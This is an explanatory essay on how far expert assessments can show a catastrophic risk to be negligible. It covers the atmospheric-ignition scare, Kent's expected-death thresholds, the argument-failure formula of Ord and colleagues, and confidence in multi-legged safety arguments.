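# How far expert assessments can justify calling a catastrophic risk negligible

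## What "negligible" means when everyone could die

A global catastrophic risk is a possible event that would kill much or all of humanity. Some are natural, such as a large asteroid impact. Others come from human activity, including nuclear weapons, high-energy physics experiments, research on dangerous pathogens, and advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and laboratories often ask experts how likely a disaster is before a new activity of this kind goes ahead, and experts have sometimes answered that the risk is negligible. Such an answer is an assessment, a reasoned expert judgement of how likely a harm is, with or without a number. Whether it justifies going ahead depends on how small a probability must be to count as negligible and whether the evidence can support a probability that small.

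The physicist Arthur Compton gave an early answer to how small such a risk must be. He ran the University of Chicago laboratory responsible for the reactors that would make plutonium for atomic bombs. In 1942 Edward Teller had suggested to a small group of physicists at Berkeley that the heat of a fission explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the worry to Compton in person. Seventeen years later the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage, in which Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporising the earth above about three in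 a million. Buck wrote that the figure was slightly lower and the work continued. Compton also told her that Nazi rule would have been better than risking the end of mankind, which seems inconsistent with accepting a chance of just under three in a million.

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that number. The best-known technical analysis, a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, contains no comparable figure. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen would release energy with the rate at which hot electrons would radiate it away through the transparent air, and called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. Where data were missing, they chose the more dangerous assumption, such as that nitrogen nuclei react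 about as readily as their physical size permits. Loss still exceeded gain at every temperature they considered, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but mentioned a "distant probability" that the atmosphere might burn in some more complicated way. They thought further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion reactions directly and found them less probable than the 1946 report had assumed (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Compton's figure can't be derived from any of this, because a safety factor is a ratio between two energy rates and the report offers no way to convert it into a probability of disaster.

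Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos and had made the first calculations in 1942, thought no such conversion was possible. His wording hardened over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called existing bombs safe "by enormous margins", but allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that theoretical physics was wrong somewhere. In 1976 he told a professor who had revived Compton's figure that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (also quoted in Inside Science). When Kent asked him about the episode through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe answered that the 1946 analysis was definitive and left no room for a meaningful statement about probabilities. He said Compton had probably made the number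 up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

It is uncertain whether Compton really said it. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports Bethe's view that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks she probably had not, since Compton had every reason to correct her and apparently never did. Horgan also misquotes the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the original.

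### Degrees of belief, estimates and bounds

Bethe's last two remarks look inconsistent, because if no probability applies, Compton's cannot be too large. They are consistent if we distinguish frequency from belief. The probability of a roulette number describes how often it comes up over many spins. The ignition of the atmosphere has no such frequency, because the laws of nuclear physics either let the reaction spread or they do not, and the answer was fixed long before anyone built a bomb. The uncertainty in 1942 was in what physicists knew.

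A probability can also express a degree of belief, which is how strongly a person expects a claim to be true given the evidence, on a scale from zero to one. Bets give this number a rough meaning. Someone whose degree of belief in ignition is three in a million should think three dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays a million dollars if the atmosphere ignites, ignoring the fact that nobody would survive to collect. Bethe denied that ignition had a frequency, so when he called Compton's figure far too large, he was reporting a degree of belief, or at least an upper limit on his own. Assessments of unprecedented catastrophes nearly always have to rely on degrees of belief, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

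Compton's figure, as Buck reported it, was an estimate of how likely the event was. Physicists writing about later scares have more often given an upper bound, a value that the probability does not exceed if their reasoning is right. They usually derive it from something that has not happened. If the risk were greater than some value *p*, astronomers should already see damage in nature, and they see none. The true probability may be anywhere below the bound, including exactly zero, and Kent accepts that it is zero for the collider disasters he discusses if current theory is correct.

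People easily confuse an upper bound on a probability with an estimate of it. The legal scholar Johnson points out in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that a bound of one in a billion does not mean one disaster in every billion trials. Still, anyone who has only a bound must decide as if the probability were as high as the bound allows. Kent proposes asking whether we would proceed if we knew that the probability equalled the bound. If not, the bound alone is insufficient reassurance, though it may help alongside other arguments. Johnson agrees that a bound can be a sensible substitute for an estimate, especially when the benefits of an experiment are hard to determine. He also notes that experimenters have little to gain from publishing a bound that the public will mistake for an estimate.

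### Counting expected deaths

Kent wrote his paper because physicists had calculated an upper limit on a catastrophic risk and called that level of risk safe. One group put the chance that a new collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, would destroy the Earth during its ten-year run at less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Kent thought nobody could judge such a figure without also considering the size of the possible loss.

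He measures risk by expected deaths, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With a world population of about 6 billion, a probability of one in 50 million comes to 120 expected deaths. For fewer than one expected death, the probability must be below 1 ÷ (6 × 10⁹), or roughly 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. It should be well below that, since no one would call an experiment's health effects negligible if it were certain to kill one person. Compton's three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths with the 1945 world population of roughly 2.3 billion.

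Álvaro de Rújula, who led the safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. His objection has some merit. Either everybody dies or nobody does, and the most likely number of deaths is zero. The average of 120 deaths can never occur, so it is not obvious why it should guide a decision.

Kent's answer rests on two premises from ordinary risk analysis. One is risk aversion, the habit of mind that makes insurance worth buying: a community should regard a gamble as at least as bad as the average of its outcomes. The other is that the cost per death does not fall as the toll rises, so that killing a million people is at least a million times as bad as killing one. Write *V* for the value of an outcome (negative for harms), *p* for the probability and *N* for the population. Then

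*V*(gamble) ≤ *p* × *V*(*N* deaths) ≤ *V*(*pN* deaths).

The left-hand step follows from risk aversion, and the right-hand step follows from the premise about how bad the deaths are. Applied to the Brookhaven bound, these premises imply that a one-in-50-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people. A critic who disputes this conclusion has to reject one of the premises. The second is easier to challenge, because it requires a judgement about how bad the last few billion deaths are compared with the first few.

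Everyday risks of this size don't show that such a risk is negligible when everyone could die, because they are risks of one person's death. Kent acknowledges that an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack is comparable. But an experiment certain to kill 120 people chosen at random from the whole world would not be harmless, even though each person's risk would also be one in 50 million.

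A negligible risk must have an expected death toll far below one, while an acceptable risk can have a higher one, but only if the public would tolerate that many certain deaths for the sake of the project. Kent guesses that most people would set the limit for the Brookhaven collider below ten deaths, and he is confident that no government would have approved it at 120.

### Comparison with existing rules

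Guesses about public tolerance are uncertain, so Kent turned to rules regulators had already written. He used the advice that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board issued in 1992 on burying solid radioactive waste. The Health Protection Agency's *Radiological Protection Objectives for the Land-based Disposal of Solid Radioactive Wastes* (2009), which replaced that advice, restates the old figures. The 1992 advice limited the yearly risk from any single site to one in 100,000 for an average member of the most exposed group, and set designers a target of one in a million, a level people generally regard as of little concern.

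The exposed group is often small, and Kent reads the policy as refusing to accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone would mean six billion deaths, 1.2 billion times as many. Dividing one in a million by 1.2 billion gives a little under 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion, so a consistent policy would keep the yearly probability of killing everyone well below that.

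This step is less certain than the arithmetic, because to reach 10⁻¹⁵ Kent also has to claim that regulators care about total expected deaths. The Board framed its main figures as risks to an individual, and a limit on individual risk does not tighten as more people share the risk. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody exposes each person to a one-in-a-million risk, which on its face meets the design target. By Kent's account, the Board also set a separate limit of one in a million a year for rare natural events that could cause serious radiation injury, which partly supports his claim. The Health Protection Agency now gives no number for such events and asks designers to make their probability as low as reasonably achievable.

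American spaceflight regulators set both kinds of limit in one rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety criteria*, as of August 2026, an operator may launch a rocket only if the probability of a casualty is at most one in a million for any individual member of the public, and the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole is at most 0.0001. A launch with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 6 billion people would pass the individual test, but its expected toll of 6,000 would exceed the collective limit by a factor of 60 million. To pass both tests, the probability of killing everyone would have to be at most about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per launch.

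The drafters had falling debris and toxic clouds in mind, so applying their rule to human extinction is an extrapolation. But regulators in this area of public safety routinely multiply a small probability by the number of people exposed, the calculation De Rújula called "absurd".

### People not yet born

So far the count covers only people now alive. Kent next supposes that humanity might last for the Earth's remaining billion years or so, with about 10¹⁰ people alive at a time and lives of about 100 years. Extinction today would then mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the present population. The tolerable probability shrinks by the same factor, to well below 10⁻²² a year.

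Kent calls this calculation crude and admits that it is hard to say whose loss it is, since people who never exist cannot miss anything. In support, he cites the radiation advice that people at any future time deserve at least as much protection as people have now. The Health Protection Agency kept that principle in 2009. But protecting people who will exist from harm is very different from placing a value on people who would never be born if humanity died out. The agency also advised against calculating numerical risks beyond about a million years, because assumptions about the natural environment become too speculative. With that horizon, Kent's method gives 10¹⁴ lives and a limit near 10⁻¹⁹.

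He puts the choice without arithmetic, asking whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone, if the planet stayed fit for life. People who answer yes place a high value on future generations, while the rest need no limit stricter than 10⁻¹⁵.

### Objections

One objection is that this reasoning ignores benefits. No risk is worth taking without some benefit, so a standard that counts only harm will always be too strict. Kent replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already takes benefits into account, because people would reject a collider that was certain to kill 120 people even if they knew what physics stood to gain. He concedes more on the figure of 10⁻¹⁵, since basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many future lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. But he does not accept that benefits can make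 a risk negligible. They can show that it is worth taking, which the experiment's defenders had not argued.

Others told him that such standards would bring research, and much else, to a halt. He thought this premature. Regulators already work with limits of one in a million, and he saw no reason why careful effort could not reduce the risk from a specific mechanism by many more powers of ten. At Brookhaven, more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have tightened the bounds considerably. He accepted that a strict policy would need rethinking if it proved impossible to apply consistently. This reply is reasonable, but he named no assessment that had reached 10⁻¹⁵. He took more seriously the objection that people do not organise their lives around survival, and that a species need not either. He called this arguable, but said that policy counts lives because people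 share that value more widely than most others, and no alternative measure has similar support.

The objection most influential among the people running colliders compares new risks with existing ones. Astronomers estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Since humans might survive the impact, the risk of extinction from this cause is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. According to the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a stricter version, far smaller. Kent reports that many thoughtful people find this persuasive and as many find it irrational, and he agrees with the second group. Everyone now living will very probably die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent. Engineers may also be able to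 deflect asteroids, so we may not have to accept even the natural risk.

The candidate thresholds end up very far apart.

| Standard | Greatest probability of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| Compton's remark, as Buck reported it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one bomb test |
| Asteroid test | about 10⁻⁹ a year |
| Expected deaths below one | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the whole activity |
| US launch rule, scaled to 6 billion people | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per launch |
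| British radiation policy, as Kent scales it | 10⁻¹⁵ a year |
| The same, counting future lives over a billion years | 10⁻²² a year |

### Whether any probability is small enough to ignore

Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of deaths sets no probability below which the risk can be ignored. If 10¹⁷ lives are at stake, a scenario with one chance in 10¹⁶ of being true carries ten expected deaths, and such scenarios are easy to invent. One response is the *de minimis* principle, named after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. It holds that below some probability, a reasonable person may treat an outcome as impossible, however bad it would be.

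Jos Engelen, CERN's chief science officer, defended something close to this in *The New Yorker* in 2007. He said that quantum mechanics gives a pen lying on a table a tiny probability of falling through it, yet this never happens. CERN officials were instructed to call the probability of a collider disaster zero, and to avoid calling it very small. Johnson, who recounts the interview, calls the comparison a straw man. Critics of the collider had described a particular mechanism that current theory seemed to permit, whereas possibilities like the pen's fall exist for everything. Johnson would still accept some cut-off, and would think it perfectly safe to ignore a chance of 10⁻⁴⁰ even with the planet at stake. An American appeals court rejected any cut-off in a 1946 judgment he cites, about coal mining that threatened to undermine railway tracks, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble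 with human life, at whatever odds".

The court's position is hard to follow in practice, since every train journey carries some risk of death. A fixed cut-off is also a problem because small risks add up. If anyone may ignore a probability just under one in a billion, a million separate experiments may each go ahead, and together they bring the chance of disaster close to one in a thousand. The result also depends on whether the risk is calculated for a single collision, a day of operation or the machine's whole life.

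At 10⁻⁴⁰ little of this matters in practice, because the figure is far below even Kent's strictest limit, but the figure itself is hard to believe. Johnson took it from a talk by the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had calculated how unlikely it was that a certain kind of star would have survived if the collider could make dangerous black holes. The calculation depends on the physics and the working behind it, and the chance of a mistake in either is vastly greater than one in 10⁴⁰. The same problem arises at 10⁻¹⁵, and perhaps at three in a million. Whichever threshold a society adopts, someone has to show that the risk is below it, and whether they can depends on how low a probability each kind of evidence can support.

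## Why an assessment's own fallibility limits what it can show

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This figure is a conditional estimate, a probability that holds only if the report's argument is sound. It leaves out the chance that the argument is wrong. The report could not have fully included that chance, because judging an argument's reliability takes a further argument, which may also be wrong. People deciding whether to go ahead need a probability that doesn't assume the argument is sound.

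Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much a risk estimate can change once you allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* had raised a similar concern in 2005. It objected to a claimed limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from particle accelerators, partly because a limit that low needs equally strong grounds for trusting the argument.

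### From the reported figure to the risk itself

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the assessment's argument is sound. ¬A ("not A") is argument failure, meaning the theory, model or calculation behind the assessment is wrong. P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe. P(X | A) is its probability if the argument is sound, which is the estimate in the report. P(X | ¬A) is its probability if the argument has failed.

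The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with the argument unsound, and never both, so the two probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A), and the same holds with ¬A in place of A. Substituting gives

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A).

In Ord and colleagues' example, the report looks very solid, and they give its argument only a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. They think a catastrophe very unlikely even then, and give that a one-in-a-thousand chance too. With the report's own figure of one in a billion,

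P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument was flawed rather than sound.

Better calculation hardly lowers the total at this point. Replacing the report's 10⁻⁹ with the 10⁻⁴⁰ that Johnson took from Mangano's talk reduces it from 1.001 in a million to 1.000 in a million. Correcting for possible error in the report also matters only when the reported probability is very low. If the report had put the chance at 10%, the same doubts would have changed it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The stakes must also be high, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is not worth a second study.

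By the same formula, P(X) can never be smaller than P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A), so any limit on acceptable risk also applies to that product. Kent's requirement of less than one expected death put the limit at 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe if it does fail must be below 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. For the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ that he derived from British radiation policy, that probability must be below 10⁻¹².

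The example uses two probabilities of one in a thousand. The one for argument failure has some support from estimates of how many papers journals would retract if every paper received close scrutiny. The other is a guess, and most of the dispute over the formula is about how anyone could improve on it.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, made the same point with an election forecast. In his example, a statistical model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Alexander would be far less confident than that, because more than once in a billion times a political scientist gets confused, a programmer leaves in a fatal bug, or someone publishing the results swaps the candidates' names.

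If an election model is broken, and there are two candidates and no other information, the incumbent's chance of losing is one half. If the chance that the model is broken is one in a thousand, the incumbent's overall chance of losing is about one in 2,000, even if the model's own figure is much smaller. The reader's external confidence therefore differs from the model's internal confidence because it allows for the model being broken.

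Alexander drew from this the rule of thumb that an argument you are 99% sure is sound can reduce your probability for the thing it argues against by a factor of a hundred at most. He was writing about online commenters who had put the chance of a collider destroying the world as low as one in 10²⁵. In the symbols above, the greatest possible reduction is a factor of 1 ÷ P(¬A), starting from the probability the reader would have held without the argument. Ord and colleagues' example fits the rule, since a starting probability of one in a thousand and an argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing give one in a million.

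Alexander's most extreme case came from a creationist website. Someone had calculated that the proteins of a living cell had one chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together at random, and concluded that God must have assembled them. Alexander thought the arithmetic was probably right. But the calculation assumes that the proteins came together by pure chance, which is not how biologists think life developed, so the figure has almost no bearing on whether a creator was involved.

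Some assessors call a catastrophe impossible instead of giving a probability, as Bethe did with the ignition of the atmosphere and as CERN instructed its officials to do with its collider. This sets P(X | A), and therefore the first term of the formula, to zero, but leaves the second term unchanged.

The statistician Dennis Lindley had a general principle against such zeros, which he named Cromwell's rule. In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the general assembly of the Church of Scotland, begging its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's rule is that nobody should give a probability of zero to anything that logic alone does not exclude. The reason lies in Bayes' theorem, which governs how a probability should change with evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

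P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

If the prior probability P(H) is zero, Bayes' theorem keeps the probability of H at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley's example was the moon being made of green cheese. Someone who gives that a probability of exactly zero would have to keep rejecting it even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

Alexander goes further than Lindley and argues that even mathematical theorems aren't certain, because mathematicians have found errors in many accepted proofs. Cromwell's rule forbids putting the chance of a disaster at zero, but a physicist can follow it and still put the chance at 10⁻⁴⁰.

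### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually consider two sources of uncertainty, the choice of model and the values put into it. Ord and colleagues found this division too crude because it leaves out arithmetic errors and failures of the background theory. They ask separately whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model is adequate (M) and whether the calculation is correct (C). An adequate theory or model need not be true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false in detail but predicts the paths of asteroids well enough for us to tell whether one will hit the Earth.

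In the asteroid case, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model contains the positions, speeds and masses of particular bodies, along with decisions about what to leave out, such as the other planets or the asteroid's inner structure. The calculation works out the path from the model. Assuming that arithmetical slips have nothing to do with the quality of the theory or the model,

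P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The middle term depends on T because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate.

Each kind of failure has happened to capable people. Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat through the Earth to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His theory failed because nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within. In 1954 the designers of a hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics well enough, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

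The 1946 Los Alamos report chose the more dangerous value wherever a measurement was missing. This approach protects a conclusion against bad data, but not against a model that omits a process altogether.

Long arguments are more fragile than they look because every step has to be correct. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in one influential collider safety paper. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would still have about a 0.3% chance of failing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example using a fragment of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. To have 95% confidence in the whole, one would need 99.3% confidence in each of seven parts.

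### Doubt as a limit on what an expert can claim

Engineers who certify safety software derived a very similar formula in a different way. They describe a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed in an emergency. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) imagined an expert who will say only that, with confidence 1 − x, the probability of failure is below y. They asked what a cautious person should conclude from this.

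The worst case consistent with the statement is that the probability of failure is exactly y if the expert is right, and that the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

In the argument-failure formula, y is the estimated probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and x is the chance that the argument fails. If disaster is certain when the argument fails, the total probability of disaster is always larger than x. An expert with a one-in-a-thousand doubt about the argument therefore can't guarantee a failure rate better than one in a thousand, however small y is.

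The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station that went through licensing in the early 1990s. The original plan required its software protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The industry's experts could not agree that the evidence gave enough confidence in that figure. After a review of the whole plant, which also had a simpler hardware backup, the regulators accepted one in 1,000. Some of the discussion seemed to rest on the idea that anyone reasonably confident in one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues calculated that this would require 99.91% confidence in the one in 10,000 figure, but nobody involved had said how confident they were.

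Johnson applies similar reasoning to CERN's collider, and argues that the upper limit on its risk is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. This is correct as an upper limit but would be absurd as an estimate, because it would assume that the collider will destroy the Earth if the assessment contains any flaw.

For ordinary systems, testing quickly strengthens what an expert can guarantee. An expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.0005 can at first guarantee only that it is no higher than 0.0105. After 50 demands without a failure, that bound falls to 0.00057. Fifty successes barely distinguish a good system from an excellent one, but they nearly rule out a very unreliable one, the possibility that accounted for most of the original bound. With a hazard that could kill everyone, such tests could cause the catastrophe, unless equivalent events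 have already occurred naturally, as physicists argue that cosmic ray collisions have for particle colliders.

Even unlimited testing cannot take the guarantee below the expert's original y unless the expert thinks there is some chance, however small, that the system has no faults at all. In that case, a long enough run of successes will push that chance towards certainty. Bishop and colleagues suspected that real experts would find it easier to believe in a faultless system than in a flawed one with an extraordinarily low failure rate. Similarly, a physicist can reasonably believe that the laws of nature forbid the reaction from spreading through the atmosphere, but it is harder to see why anyone would believe that they permit it once in 10¹⁵ explosions.

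### What a second argument adds

A second argument can guard against the failure of the first, because the conclusion survives if either one holds. If two arguments each fail with probability 10⁻³, and their failures are independent (one failing does not make the other more likely to fail), both will fail with probability 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each argument's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as a wrong measurement that both rely on. This common-cause failure has probability 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. The remaining failures coincide by chance less than once in a million times, so the probability that both arguments fail stays at about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than if their failures were independent. Adding a third argument with the same weakness would leave the figure at about 10⁻⁴, because the common cause would defeat it too.

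| Two arguments, each failing with probability 10⁻³ | Chance that both fail | Added risk if catastrophe then has a 10⁻³ chance |
|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| A tenth of failures share a cause | about 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Always fail together | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

The last column may overstate the strength of the two arguments together. If two apparently separate arguments both fail, that suggests a basic misunderstanding, and the chance of catastrophe could be higher than if only one had failed.

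Engineers call a case with several lines of support a multi-legged argument. A typical one combines a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification with a long run of tests. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, explained why one leg may not be enough. Suppose the program passes 4,603 tests in a row. Standard statistics then gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real use. A 1% doubt about that assumption raises the total doubt from 1% to about 2%, and more tests of the same kind could never bring it below 1%. A proof does not depend on how representative the tests are, so it can support the claim where they are weak.

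How much a second leg adds depends on whether the assumptions behind the two legs tend to fail together. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each leg alone gives 81% confidence in the claim, with a 10% chance that its assumptions are false. Two legs give 89.1% confidence if there is a 1% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, as independence would imply. They give 85.5% if that chance is 5%, and no improvement if the two sets are always false together. Bloomfield and Littlewood did not expect independence in practice. If engineers find that their tests misrepresented real use, they should also wonder whether they wrote the specification correctly, because either mistake suggests that they misunderstood what the system had to do.

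Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied that link in detail. In their model, an expert cannot directly observe whether the specification is correct, or whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if the program has passed each test, is correct. An error in one makes an error in the other more likely. In a favourable example, each leg of the argument alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 about the claim. If the legs were independent, the two together would leave a doubt of 0.0144. The model gives 0.045, which is nearly two-thirds less than one leg leaves but about three times the figure for independent legs. In another example, adding a proof to testing reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

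A successful proof slightly lowered confidence if the correctness of the specification and that of the test oracle were linked strongly enough. Littlewood and Wright had assumed, pessimistically, that any program would pass a check against a wrong specification. A pass was therefore more likely if the specification was wrong than if it was right, which made it mild evidence of a wrong specification. That cast doubt on the oracle, and so on the tests. They took no position on whether real experts' beliefs ever behave like this.

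Even if nothing is known about how two arguments depend on each other, probability theory limits the chance that both fail. Under these limits, called the Fréchet bounds, that chance cannot exceed the chance that the more reliable argument fails, and it may be as low as zero when each is fairly reliable. If each argument has a 10⁻³ chance of failing, the chance that both fail could be anything from zero to 10⁻³. Adding a second, equally reliable argument is therefore not guaranteed to reduce the chance of error until someone shows that its weaknesses differ from the first's.

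Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, build such doubts into their method. If testing leaves a doubt of 5% and automated code analysis leaves 10%, and the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by their confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90%, the total drops to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh if dependence is the only worry, because under the Fréchet limits the combined confidence should never fall below that of the stronger method. But the example shows how much of the gain from combining methods depends on the claim that they are independent, which engineers seldom support with separate evidence.

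Assessors can try to make a second argument differ from the first by choosing assumptions that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances. Bloomfield and Littlewood expected that such an argument would usually need more evidence, because it may assume less. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and having one team look for danger while another makes a neutral assessment. They also suggest checking whether a method correctly predicts smaller and more frequent accidents. Repeating a calculation guards against arithmetic errors, but two teams trained in the same physics will still share any mistake in the theory.

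### Objections to the formula

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument should raise a very low probability estimate. If the argument puts a risk at one in a billion, there is almost no room below that figure, so practically any probability one might hold after discovering a flaw would be higher. They accept that in the middle of the scale a flaw is no reason to raise the estimate, because the true probability might also be lower. When an argument calls an event nearly certain, doubt about the argument lowers the probability.

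Alexander tests the objection with an example in which you think an election is even, and a madman reports a hallucination of an angel who gave the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion. Nobody would adopt that figure on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Weak evidence leaves you near the probability you started with. This is convincing for the election, where the starting probability is one half, but for a catastrophe the conclusion depends on what starting probability is sensible.

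Ord and colleagues might themselves be wrong, and they say so. They suppose a 90% chance that their reasoning is mistaken and that the report's one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10% goes to their own figure of one in a million, and the average is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷.

Even a reader who thinks the argument for a higher risk is probably wrong should therefore raise the reported risk a hundredfold. To keep roughly the original figure, the reader would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the argument was wrong.

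Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world and any proof might contain an error. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to it. The expected losses cancel, so you may do either. When a hazard has a specific proposed mechanism, refraining carries no matching danger, so the losses do not cancel.

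Their formula is a theorem, but its output is only as good as the probabilities someone puts into it, and no theorem supplies those. The method could therefore mislead even if decision theory is sound, contrary to what they claim.

Lotteries raise a different difficulty, because people do know some very small probabilities. If Bob holds one of a billion tickets for a single prize, his chance of winning is one in a billion. Alexander agrees that it would be silly to raise this to one in a million because our understanding of lotteries might be faulty. Someone may have rigged the draw, but we have no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. In the formula, P(X | ¬A) is also one in a billion, so the overall probability does not change however likely the argument is to fail.

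Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes chances within a model, such as one in 38 for a number at roulette, from uncertainty about the model itself. In a fair description of a lottery, the tickets are interchangeable and their chances must add up to one, so each ticket's chance would still be small under most errors in the model, but not all. Alexander imagines an official who decides that everyone is a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If that counts as winning, this scenario probably has a chance greater than one in a billion, so it accounts for most of Bob's chance of winning. The possible outcomes of a new physics experiment are not interchangeable in this way, so the same reasoning cannot make us as certain that the experiment is safe.

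### Whether a failed proof of safety is evidence of danger

None of these replies shows that P(X | ¬A) is anywhere near one in a thousand. If a physicist published a proof that dropping pencils is harmless, and a colleague found a fatal mistake in it, nobody would start to fear dropping pencils. Finding a flaw returns readers to roughly what they believed before they saw the proof, so if they thought disaster almost inconceivable then, they should still think so. The formula therefore sets no positive lower limit on P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A) that applies to every assessment.

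This also weakens the reply that there is almost no room for the probability to be below one in a billion. Suppose the reported figure is an upper bound, as in most collider assessments. A reader who would put the probability of disaster at 10⁻²⁰ without the assessment has no reason to raise it just because the derivation of the bound might contain an error.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, gives a general reason to expect very low starting probabilities, though he does not discuss Ord and colleagues' formula. He criticises longtermism, the view that improving the far future matters more than almost anything else. Some longtermists argue that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to settle what we should do. Thorstad replies that 1% is a lot to grant without evidence. For example, he would assign a probability below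 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He argues that competing claims about the future cannot all be true, so most of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who assigns a larger one has to argue for it.

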